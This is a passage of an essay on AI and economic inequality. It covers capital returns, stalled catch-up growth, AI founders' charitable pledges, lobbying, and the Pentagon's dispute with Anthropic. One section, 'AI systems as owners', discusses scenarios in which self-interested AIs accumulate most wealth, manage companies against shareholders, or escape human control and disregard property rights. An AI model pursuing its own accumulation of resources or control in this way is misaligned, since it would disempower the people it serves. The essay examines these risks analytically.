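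"Enough time" could mean a very long time. In the example, staking a fifth of one's wealth each round produces only three times as much after 100 rounds as staking a twentieth. If investors made one such bet a year, the difference between saving 90% and saving 50% would make their wealth diverge much sooner than their different attitudes to risk would.

### Why poor countries may stop catching up

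The poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, because they had many workers who became much more productive with imported machines and methods. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that this catch-up will stop once capital can easily replace workers. According to Trammell and Patel's summary of this result, countries' incomes per person will then stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with.

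Suppose a poor country has a tenth of a rich country's income per person. If its income grew by 6% a year and the rich country's by 2%, it would catch up in about 60 years. If both countries instead got all their income from capital, with the same saving rate and the same return, the poor country would stay at a tenth of the rich one's income. It could still catch up by saving more. At a 20% return, it would take about 33 years if it saved 90% of its income and the rich country saved 50%, but few governments could ask that of people with little to live on.

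Natural resources would help some countries. For example, American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil. But resources earn only a small share of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

Wossnig shows that even a rich country could fall behind if it buys its AI from abroad. In his model of such a country, which he likens to the United Kingdom, about an eighth of output leaves each year as licence fees. The AI's foreign owners use their surplus to buy shares in the country's capital and eventually own about 70% of it. If the fees grow as automation spreads, the owners end up with almost all of it. The result depends on the fees lasting, and much less money would leave if open-weight models kept the price of AI close to its cost.

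Investors in poorer countries also have less access to AI companies. Anthropic offered shares to small investors in the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and 11 European countries, but not in India, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO country-wise broker list across markets*. Indians could buy shares once trading began, so they missed only the chance to buy at the offer price.

### Could old wealth become obsolete?

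One critic of Laine's essay thinks "capital" is too broad a category to be useful. The critic argues that when AI replaces labour, value will move to whatever is scarcest next, such as chip factories, electricity or rare earths, and the owners of other assets will fall behind. Laine replied that chip factories and power stations are themselves capital. Both points can be right, because a change in what is scarce would move wealth from some owners to others without restoring wages.

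The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a stronger historical case in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocracies held most of the capital and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, even in countries that had no violent revolution. The new economy needed factories and railways more than farmland, and most of the growth went to newcomers. Landowners did not know how much a factory on their land would earn, so they could not charge industrialists the full value of the site. Investors today could try to avoid the landowners' mistake by diversifying, but Millidge points out that nobody can buy a share of every start-up.

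Readers disagreed about his example. Some pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, while others noted that most noble families disappeared from the wealthy class through revolution, land reform or slow decline. Nobody in the discussion had figures for the typical family.

Millidge also argues that old owners lose control of a growing economy unless they capture all of its growth. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, half of the growth that would have gone to the original owners goes to newcomers instead. The owners' share falls from 100% to 75% after one doubling and to 24% after five. If newcomers take only 1% of that growth, the owners still have almost 98% after five doublings. Millidge thinks that incumbents capture less than half of new value today. Christiano considered a similar objection in 2014, that some people might profit from lucky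 opportunities at the expense of other owners. He replied that in a machine economy those "people" are another kind of capital, and somebody with 1% of the world's resources will own 1% of them. His answer works as long as the newcomers are machines that belong to someone.

### Dividing fortunes among children

A tycoon with four children leaves each a quarter of the fortune, and if they each have four children, each grandchild gets a sixteenth. Alexander notes that dividing wealth among heirs has reduced many large fortunes, but he doubts that it will do so again when returns are very high. It makes a family fall behind only if others divide their wealth less, and even then a higher saving rate can outweigh it. In the example of the two families that start with $1 million and earn 20%, if the one that saves 90% has four children and the one that saves 50% has two, each of the first family's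 heirs will have $36 million after 30 years and each of the second's about $9 million.

Artificial wombs and robot nannies could let rich people have thousands of children each and divide their fortunes among them. Alexander thinks some might do this, but that others would keep their families small and their fortunes intact. Trammell and Patel think birth rates would decide who inherits most only if governments had already put a limit on inequality.

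### AI systems as owners

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who commented on Trammell and Patel's essay, thinks AIs will most likely end up owning the capital and the human share will fall to roughly zero. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, finds it odd that Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts to collect a growing share of wealth but do not consider AIs.

Trammell and Patel's own reasoning supports this objection. An AI that wanted nothing for itself could save all its income, would never die, and could follow the Kelly rule exactly. Suppose AIs own 1% of all wealth and people own the other 99%. Both earn 20% a year, but the AIs save everything while people save half. The AIs would own 12% of all wealth after 30 years, 65% after 60 and 98% after 100.

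This could happen only if AIs could own property, or act as if they did. The law does not now let AIs own property, but some writers want to change that to give AIs a stake in the legal system. Keeping ownership in human hands might not be enough to prevent it. Millidge observes that managers usually know far more about a company than its shareholders, and that AI managers would have an even greater advantage. One of his readers replied that the problem would disappear if people could build AIs that were both competitive and fully loyal. A person with 10% of the capital would then have 10% of the managers and workers devoted to making them richer. Millidge agrees that companies have little commercial reason to build AIs that pursue their own interests, since obedient ones would be more useful. He worries that somebody will build self-interested AIs anyway, through error, malice or a gradual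 increase in autonomy.

Even then, he thinks, people might live much better than they do now while their share of the economy shrank towards zero. Christiano was more worried, and warned that influence could pass to machines with alien values without any single catastrophe.

### Whether property rights would survive

All these forecasts of lasting fortunes assume that somebody enforces ownership. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks a superhuman AI would have no reason to care about human property law. The analyst Ben Thompson expects that such an AI would either escape human control or create so much abundance that people would change their ideas about property. One of Mowshowitz's readers thinks extreme inequality would itself destroy property rights, because people with no stake in a system stop defending it.

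Alexander thinks it unlikely that a benevolent AI will level out human inequalities, because AI companies will want their systems to obey the company, and governments will want them to obey the government.

If property rights collapsed, whoever controlled the machines would decide who got what, and the result could be more unequal than the distribution under property law. Christiano's argument does not rely on property law. He defines control by whose purposes the resources serve, so in his model a successful seizure changes who is in control but does not make control any less durable. Redistributing wealth equally just once would not keep it equal, since the two families in the example start with the same wealth and one has eight times as much as the other 30 years later.

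### Whether governments would tax the fortunes away

Alexander thinks it fairly likely that governments would step in. Voters who accept inequality while capitalism drives growth may be less patient with billionaires who don't work and never die. Governments would need to keep the largest fortunes growing more slowly than the economy. If the economy grew by 10% a year and a family saved 90% of a 20% return, it would take an annual wealth tax of about 7% to slow the family's fortune to the economy's growth rate. A one-time tax would do much less, since a fortune growing by 18% a year would recover from a 5% tax in under four months.

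In November 2026, 52% of California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents with more than $1 billion, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Opponents had outspent supporters by ten to one. Voters also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets. Voters elsewhere were friendlier to taxes on high incomes. Washington State kept its 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates for people who earn more. But these taxes miss most of a founder's wealth, which is in unsold shares.

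The vote is weak evidence about an automated economy, since most Californians still live on wages and many feared losing tax revenue. Laine instead bases his pessimism on Walter Scheidel's history *The Great Leveler*, which attributes every large past fall in inequality to war, revolution, state collapse or plague. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work.

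Owners can also leave to avoid a tax. Billionaires who had already moved out of California put about $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth, beyond the reach of its proposed wealth tax, according to a Stanford study reported in CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax*. Leaving a country is harder than leaving a state, but capital can move without its owner. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor who has equal amounts of capital in two countries when one raises its taxes. If the investor earns 5% and puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the first in around a decade. At a return of 100%, this takes less than a year.

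## Whether moving wealth to AI developers would lower inequality

If owners can move capital out of reach of a tax, old fortunes might still shrink if AI moves wealth from existing capital holders to AI developers. The argument that this would make the long run more equal, reconstructed here from claims by writers who do not all accept the conclusion, has four premises:

1. AI takes value from assets that people already own. Beren Millidge's account of the landed aristocracy, which lost its dominance to industry, is the main historical case for this.
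2. The people who gain are not the people who lose. Trammell and Patel accept this for as long as people, not machines, found the new companies.
3. The gainers are more numerous than the losers, or they give more away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that they should give.
4. The change lasts. Paul Christiano and Rudolf Laine both think that the pattern of ownership at the time of automation could persist for a very long time, though Laine dreads the prospect.

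All four have to hold. If the third fails, for instance, new owners replace old ones and everyone else stays where they were.

### What a transfer does to the Gini coefficient

Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 own all the capital in equal shares. The Gini coefficient is 0.90, and the top 1% (ten people) hold 10% of the capital. The table shows how different transfers change both measures. Each transfer of half the capital takes half of what each of the 100 owners holds.

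| Transfer | Gini | Share of the ten richest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 10% |
| 100 other people replace all 100 owners | 0.90 | 10% |
| Half the capital goes to 10 of the existing owners | 0.945 | 55% |
| Half goes to 10 newcomers | 0.935 | 50% |
| Half goes to 33 newcomers | 0.90 | 15% |
| Half goes to 100 newcomers | 0.80 | 5% |

If newcomers receive a fraction *s* of the capital, the Gini falls only if there are more than 100 × *s*/(2 − *s*) of them. That means more than 33 people for half the capital and more than five for a tenth. The Gini can therefore fall even if the newcomers are somewhat richer than the owners they take from, because fewer people are left with nothing. The top share can rise even when the Gini hardly changes, as in the fifth row, so conclusions about AI fortunes can depend on the measure used.

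Employees of AI companies are roughly as rich as the top 1% they would be joining. The top 1% of American households own about $44 million each on average, and Anthropic's employees, excluding the founders, had about the same at the IPO's offer price. If all of their wealth had come from the top 1%, the top 1%'s share would hardly have changed. But the seven founders had about $19.9 billion each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. That is about 450 times the average for the top 1%, so their gains concentrate wealth further at the very top.

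Employees who joined later also hold much less. Smith cites an estimate that assumes Anthropic is worth $2 trillion, about a quarter more than just after it listed. The 300 to 500 people who joined by 2023 would each have $110 million to $400 million. The roughly 3,000 who joined in 2026 would each have $10 million to $20 million, near the top 1% threshold of about $12 million. Hiring many more people on such terms would spread the gains more widely, but a company of 5,300 people is tiny compared with the 1.4 million households in the top 1%, and AI may reduce how many people AI companies need.

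Outside investors own most of Anthropic, and many of them were already rich. The third row of the table, which covers their case, has the highest Gini.

### Whether AI takes value from existing assets

AI has already reduced the market value of established companies in some industries. On 3 February 2026, days after Anthropic released a tool for routine legal work, shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which both sell legal databases, fell by more than a tenth. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value on one day in January 2025, after DeepSeek released a strong model that had been cheap to train. But share prices reflect investors' expectations, which can change, and Nvidia recovered its loss within months.

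An AI developer rarely gains as much as an existing company loses to it. Suppose law firms pay a publisher $100 million a year for research tools, and an AI product does the same job for $20 million. The publisher loses $100 million in revenue, the developer gains $20 million and the law firms keep $80 million, some of which may reach their clients. William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, which suggests that this example overstates the developer's share. Whether inequality falls therefore depends mostly on who the customers are.

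Many investors who lose money on companies hurt by AI also own shares in companies that gain from it. A broad share fund holds the legal publisher and also Amazon and Alphabet, which own large stakes in Anthropic, so an investor's gains on those two can offset the loss on the publisher. Owners are exposed only if most of their wealth is in one business, as with a family that owns a chain of translation agencies.

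AI does not appear to be hurting American companies as a whole. Corporate profit margins are near their postwar highs, and Fortune (2026) interprets the Wall Street research so far as showing that AI rewards "almost exactly the people who were already winning". It argues that firms used AI as cover to raise prices while holding wages flat, though data on margins can't show whether that was their motive. The high margins are still some evidence against the first premise, because profits should be falling if AI were destroying the value of existing businesses on a large scale.

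The premise is more plausible for houses, but in that case it works against the conclusion. Trammell and Patel argue that most of a house's value comes from the building, which provides only one outdated service, and from being near other people, which should matter less when work no longer brings people together. The landowners in Millidge's example were the richest people in their countries, whereas houses, the asset most likely to lose importance today, belong to middle-income families. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares to offset such a loss. If AI instead raised the value of corporate shares by $10 trillion and ownership stayed as it is now, the top 1% would gain about $5.1 trillion and the poorer half of households about $60 billion.

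A fall in the value of the shares that the richest people own would reduce inequality without making anyone else richer.

### Turnover among the rich

The names at the top of the wealth distribution already change quickly. In *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality*, Gomez (2016) found that fewer than 10% of the households on Forbes magazine's 1983 list of the 400 richest Americans were still on the list in 2017. About a tenth of the list drops off each year, and only 20% of the people on the 1982 list had family on the 2018 list, according to Zheng (2021). Fix (2023) counted sixteen people who have been the second-richest American since 1983, some of them more than once.

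Wealth became much more concentrated over the same decades. In 1983 the richest American, Gordon Getty, had about 75,000 times the wealth of the median American. In 2019 Jeff Bezos had about 2 million times the median, according to an earlier article by Fix (2023).

Gomez shows that turnover was itself a cause of the concentration. For example, if four people have 100, 100, 90 and 90 coins, the richest two hold 200 of the 380 coins, or 53%. Over the next year, one of those two falls to 60 coins and one of the others rises to 130. The total is still 380 and the original top two have lost a fifth of their wealth, but the two who are now richest hold 230 coins, or 61%. The top share rises because the fortune that grew to 130 coins replaces the one that fell to 60.

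Gomez splits the growth of a top share into a "within" term, which measures how much faster existing members' wealth grows than the economy, and a "displacement" term, which measures what newcomers add. From 1983 to 2017, the within term contributed 1.9% a year to the growth of the Forbes 400's share of American wealth, and the displacement term contributed 2.3%. The published version, Gomez (2023), attributes about half of the recent rise to people entering and leaving through changes in rank.

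If random gains and losses drive the turnover, the displacement term is approximately:

**displacement per year = ½ × (ζ − 1) × ν²**

Here ν (nu) measures how much individual fortunes vary around the average from year to year, and ζ (zeta) describes how quickly the number of people falls as wealth rises. A lower ζ means more inequality. With Gomez's estimates of ν = 27% and ζ = 1.5, the formula gives about 2% a year, close to the 2.3% in the data.

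The formula also has a long-run version. Once the top share stops changing, newcomers' gains exactly offset the slower wealth growth of the people already at the top, so ζ = 1 − 2μ/ν², where μ is the growth of existing members' wealth relative to the economy. Suppose rich people's wealth grows one percentage point a year more slowly than the economy. If ν is 20%, ζ is 1.5, and the top 1% would hold about 22% of wealth if the whole distribution followed a Pareto curve. If ν is 27%, ζ falls to about 1.27 and they would hold 37%. In this model, AI that made individual fortunes more volatile, without otherwise slowing the growth of wealth at the top, would make wealth more concentrated.

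Technology partly explains the turnover. Gomez finds that households entering the top tend to innovate more than the ones they displace, and that displacement was higher in periods with more innovation. Displacement has also slowed, from 3.2% a year in the 1980s to 1.5% in the 2010s. Fortunes have become less volatile, and newcomers have a wider gap to close. An AI boom could reverse the slowdown.

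Jones and Kim (2014), in *A Schumpeterian Model of Top Income Inequality*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their model, entrepreneurs' incomes grow exponentially for as long as their products stay ahead, and outsiders with better ideas replace them at random. Stripped to its simplest form, the model implies:

**income inequality at the top = growth rate of incumbents' incomes ÷ yearly chance of replacement**

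If incomes grow by 5% a year and each entrepreneur has a 10% chance each year of losing their place, the ratio of the two is 0.5 and the top 1% receive 10% of all income. Raising the chance to 15% lowers the ratio to 0.33 and the top 1%'s share to about 5%. Jones and Kim find that the ratio for American wages rose from around 0.33 in 1980 to around 0.55. They think this could reflect faster income growth, for example from the spread of the internet or lower top tax rates, or incumbents' growing ability to block rivals.

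The two models give different results because newcomers start in different places. In Jones and Kim's model, a displaced entrepreneur falls to the bottom of the income distribution and the replacement starts there too, so each replacement cuts short a long rise in income. In Gomez's model, newcomers displace people by being richer than them. Anthropic's founders went from a new company to almost $20 billion each in about five years, which is much closer to Gomez's case. Jones and Kim's model also mainly concerns pay, while Gomez's concerns wealth. Pay ends when a business fails, but a founder who has sold shares keeps the money after a rival overtakes the company.

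Creative destruction also lowers inequality only if the old firms lose. Digitopoly's *Creative Destruction and Inequality* (2016), a commentary on the model, notes that newcomers may displace people in the top 1% instead of adding to its share, but not if established companies tend to buy the newcomers. Amazon and Google have partly done this by investing early in Anthropic.

Evidence on places rather than individual fortunes fits both models. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that American states with more innovation had higher top income shares, but not higher inequality on broader measures. Areas with more innovation also had more upward mobility, mostly where the inventions came from new firms. New industries can make the rich richer while giving more people the chance to become rich. This supports the second premise of the four-premise argument and undermines the third.

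### Whether a change of owners would last

Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson studied white households in the American South after the Civil War, when emancipation ended slaveholders' claim to own other people. Families who had enslaved more people lost far more wealth by 1870 than families who had been equally rich before the war. Their sons had almost caught up with the other families' sons by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940. Marriage and connections among elite families seem to have helped more than business skill did.

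Alberto Alesina and colleagues studied China, where the Communist revolution took land from the elite and the Cultural Revolution closed off their children's education. These measures made people more equal for a generation. But half a century later, the elite's grandchildren earned about 16% more than other families' grandchildren and had more schooling, apparently because their families had passed on values and knowledge and kept their ties to relatives.

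Both studies compare families, so neither measures how total inequality changed. A 16% gap in income is also small compared with the gap between a landlord and a landless labourer. The studies do show that a family can keep some of what made it rich after its property is taken away. But the recoveries depended on people earning money through their work, contacts or businesses, and full automation would remove most of those sources of income.

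Premise four is therefore stronger after people stop working than while they still work. An AI fortune made today could fade like earlier ones, and the old rich could regain their position by investing in the next industry. A fortune held at the moment of full automation could last for generations, but any new concentration of ownership that came with it would then last too. After that point, no human founders would be left to displace old fortunes, so the last transfer before automation would need to be broad to lower inequality.

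Even then, owners could lose their shares through bad investments, without a collapse of property rights. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Trammell and Patel also implicitly assume that people will keep investing sensibly when machines think far better than they do.

### Developers who hand on what they gain

A stronger version of the argument depends less on how many people gain and more on the possibility that the few who collect the income from AI could give most of it away. Trammell and Patel allow for this when they write that a progressive tax on capital will be essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality "assuming the rich do not become unprecedentedly philanthropic". AI developers have made several promises of this kind, some much more likely to be kept than others.

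OpenAI's plan was the most ambitious. Under its original structure, investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and any profit above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander called this about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, because the public would get nearly everything if AI captured a large part of the world economy. He also admitted that the non-profit's exact mission was never clear, and that he was only guessing it meant a universal basic income.

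OpenAI gave up the cap when it reorganised in October 2025. Its investors now hold ordinary shares with no limit on their returns, and the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. Suppose, for illustration, that investors had put in $10 billion with a cap of 100 times, so that they could receive at most $1 trillion:

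| Total paid out by the company | Charity's share with the cap | Charity's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

If OpenAI is an ordinary success, the foundation is better off with the stake than it would have been under the cap. The cap would have mattered if OpenAI earned enough to change the distribution of income across a whole country, which is when redistribution matters most. OpenAI and its investors removed the cap before anyone knew whether that would happen.

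*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more general promise. A company would commit in advance to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to world output. In one illustration, it owes nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. With world output of about $120 trillion, a company with $2.4 trillion in annual profits would owe roughly $250 billion, or about a tenth.

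The idea is to get companies to commit before they know which of them will succeed. If a developer has a 1% chance of earning $2.4 trillion in some future year, the expected cost of that year's payment is only $2.5 billion. But tying payments to such large profits also limits what the clause can do. Under these brackets Anthropic would owe nothing yet, because its total revenue is running at about $68 billion a year and payments begin at $120 billion of profit. A winner that did pay a tenth of its profits would still leave the rest with its shareholders.

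### The Anthropic pledges

Anthropic's promises apply to shares that already have a market price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion at the offer price. The company has also set up a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares, and it matches staff donations. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimates of the size of the fund and the staff programme.

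| Promise | Approximate value | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% pledge | $112 billion | Each founder keeping a voluntary promise |
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | Anthropic's decisions about when and how to spend |
| Staff pledges | $23 billion | Employees following through |
| Company match for staff gifts | $53 billion | Staff gifts, after which Anthropic must contribute |

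Anthropic matches each share that longer-serving employees give with three more, and matches newer staff one for one. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to cover pledges made before the end of September 2026. The Public Benefit Fund can also grow by two percentage points each time Anthropic's valuation rises by more than 50%, with the next increase at about $124.50 a share. According to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Anthropic says these measures will dedicate roughly a fifth of its shares to the public good. That leaves about four-fifths of the company's value with people and institutions that have not pledged to give any of it away.

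The four promises total about $268 billion. If Anthropic and its staff gave that money in equal amounts to the poorer half of American households, each household would receive about $3,900, and the group's share of national wealth would rise from 2.3% to about 2.45%. They probably won't, and charities would spend most of the money on research, global health, AI safety and similar causes. That may do far more good than small cheques to Americans, but it would not show up in the distribution of American wealth. Elon Musk suggested giving the shares directly to the public. Splitting the Public Benefit Fund's $80 billion among all Americans would give each person about $235.

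More companies would have to make such promises, and on a much larger scale, before giving could offset a rising capital share. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. That is about 0.02% of household wealth.

### Whether the rich have kept such promises before

Holders of earlier fortunes have varied widely in how much they gave away. Andrew Carnegie, who wrote that a man who dies rich "dies disgraced", had given away most of his fortune by the time he died. The railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt gave comparatively little apart from the $1 million that founded a university. MacKenzie Scott has given more than $26 billion to existing charities since 2019, according to Fortune (2026). Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by KSL, thinks few technology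 executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

The closest precedent for the Anthropic pledge is the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started in 2010 and whose members promise to give away at least half of their wealth. According to Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025), the combined wealth of the original American signers has grown by 283% in 15 years, and much of their giving has gone to private foundations instead of directly to charities. Their wealth grew about 9% a year even after donations, so they would have had to give away roughly another 9% of it every year to keep it from growing. They have not necessarily broken their promise, since many are alive and the pledge allows giving at death. But high returns can easily outpace donations, and returns after full automation could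 be several times higher.

Voluntary giving also changes who remains rich. If two founders each have $20 billion and one gives away 80% while the other gives nothing, the second will own five-sixths of their combined wealth for as long as both earn the same return and save the same proportion of it. As generous people keep their pledges, the largest fortunes increasingly belong to people who made none. A pledge by one company's founders can do a great deal of good, but it cannot limit inequality among AI fortunes in general unless nearly everyone joins.

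### What would make the promises binding

Mother Jones points out that Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" that do not create binding obligations. This means nobody could take the founders to court if they changed their minds. The wording does not show that they have, since prospectuses usually warn investors against relying on promises.

The companies' legal form gives little more protection. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors can weigh the public good against shareholders' profits, but the law gives each company wide leeway to decide what counts as a benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, expects the test to come when serving the public becomes costly. Google's motto, "Don't Be Evil", which appeared in its 2004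 prospectus, had no legal force either.

Anthropic's fund has a similar weakness. It is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it can hold its shares for as long as Anthropic wants. An independent foundation would have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year and file public tax returns. Anthropic has said it will publish reports on the fund's work and will not use its shares for lobbying or political giving.

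OpenAI's profit cap shows that even a written agreement can fail. It bound investors by contract, but the general public, who stood to gain most from it, was not a party. When OpenAI and its investors both wanted to change the terms, only state attorneys general and a few people with grounds to sue could object. A binding promise therefore needs a beneficiary with the right to enforce it. A windfall clause could provide one if it named an independent trust as the recipient and required the trust's directors to sue for unpaid money.

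The simplest solution is to give the shares away now, permanently, to an organisation that the donor doesn't control. Some OpenAI employees did part of this after more than 600 of them sold $6.6 billion of shares in 2025. According to Tech Brew, they put other shares in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction. The donor can't take the money back, but the account can wait years before paying a charity. Giving to charities that are obliged to spend the money would avoid that delay.

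A practical obstacle for now is that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. In the meantime, according to Mowshowitz, the company gives employees votes on certain matters almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

Founders often have a good reason to delay a large gift, because they lose control of the company along with the shares. Anthropic's founders do not have this excuse, because each can keep a say in how they cast their controlling vote by keeping just 2% of the voting shares they had at the listing, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. Once the restrictions on their shares lift, they could make the 80% pledge irrevocable without giving up that vote.

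## How AI wealth becomes power, and how to weigh that against equality

Power is the ability to make decisions that other people have to live with. A founder who gives away most of a fortune can stay nearly as powerful by keeping a controlling vote in the company. Owners of AI can gain power by paying to influence governments, supplying services that governments can't easily replace, and deciding what their systems will do for users. Automation also weakens everyone else, because workers can no longer withhold labor that the powerful need.

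### Lobbying and election spending

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, a gap that Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes to different accounting methods. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. Congress was considering at least 99 bills on AI, and the subjects in Anthropic's filing included export controls and who should pay for data centres' electricity.

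These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic's $2.11 million was about 0.01% of its revenue for the quarter.

AI money also went into the November 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend without limit on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of the two main networks, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules that would override stricter state laws. It received $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The other network, Public First, wants stricter oversight, and its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

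Campaigners for a wealth tax put the industry's spending at about $79 million, a figure reported by Common Dreams. Other counts differ because they cover different things:

| Count | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Citation Needed | $37.3 million | Leading the Future's spending for or against candidates in 50 races |
| Sledge | $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only |
| Tax the Greedy Billionaires and P Street | about $79 million | AI industry spending in 68 House and Senate contests |
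| NDTV Profit | at least $117 million | Both networks, all spending |

The second row comes from Sledge's analysis of federal election records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The last row adds Leading the Future's $54 million to the $63 million that Public First says it spent. Both figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and 41 of them won, but many were in safe seats, so the success rate is weak evidence of the money's effect. By late October the industry's groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Their largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Bores lost.

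Other large donors also had poor results. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks together. $205 million of that went to a losing Senate campaign in Texas, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. By election day two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than they fear AI money.

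Donors can block laws more easily than they can get them passed. A federal law needs the approval of both houses of Congress, usually including 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature, so an industry can block one by winning over enough politicians at any one stage. Donors may not need to spend much if legislators avoid a subject because they remember what happened to Bores. Advertisements rarely revealed what the donors wanted. Of the 95 advertisements from the main AI groups that The New York Times reviewed, seven mentioned AI and none mentioned data centres.

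Existing capital holders use the same methods, sometimes on a larger scale. Billionaires of all kinds had put $433 million into the midterms by 1 March, about 79% of it for Republicans, according to an advocacy group's analysis in Fortune (2026). Opponents of California's billionaire tax raised more than $375 million and won. Estimates of their spending range from 10 to 250 times what supporters spent.

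The amounts so far are a poor guide to what AI fortunes could pay for. The two networks' $117 million is less than 0.03% of the $433 billion that Anthropic's founders and staff held in company shares after its listing, and even a hundred times as much would be under 3%.

### Governments that depend on a few suppliers

A supplier gains power over a government when the government needs its product and cannot buy it elsewhere. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the American military's classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to the military supply chain.

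Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other developers' models by September. Michael had good reason to present the move as a success, and Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, doubted in late October that the military had found an adequate replacement. They also describe a deeper dependence on the software company Palantir, which owns the Maven Smart System that the military uses to choose targets, even though public money paid for its development. Replacing that system would be much harder than switching the model inside it.

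The dispute also shows how much power a government has over a developer. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its new models, and the company turned both off for every customer until the restrictions ended 18 days later. Courts have only partly limited the government's power. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that a California judge permanently blocked one of the Pentagon's two risk designations in August, partly because it violated the company's right to free speech. In September an appeals court upheld the other, which lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

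Anthropic had less power over the Pentagon because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google or xAI. That competition also made it harder for Anthropic to hold out for limits on surveillance, because a rival could accept the terms it had refused. Competition between suppliers therefore limits their power over a government, but it doesn't protect citizens from that government.

### Deciding what AI systems do

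In refusing, Anthropic decided what its product would do for one very large customer. Developers also decide for everyone else which requests a model refuses, what it presents as settled fact, and which companies' services it recommends. A bank manager who disagrees with head office can bend a rule for a customer, but every copy of a model has the same training.

If 100 million voters asked the same AI assistant about an election and it changed the vote of one in a thousand, it would move 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close race. Users can compare assistants, as readers compare newspapers, but a slight bias would be harder to notice in private conversations than on a page that every reader can see.

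The June shutdown shows a cruder form of this power. Every business that had built its work around either of the two models lost access immediately and had no say in the decision. As AI does more of the work in hospitals, courts and tax offices, whoever can switch it off or change its instructions gains some control over those institutions.

### Why workers would lose their leverage

People without money have influenced governments by refusing to work, to fight or to obey. Garfinkel (2021) argues in *Is Democracy a Fad* that automation would remove this leverage. He notes that for most of the 5,000 years since the first states, nearly all governments were dictatorships, and that democracy became common only in the last 200 years.

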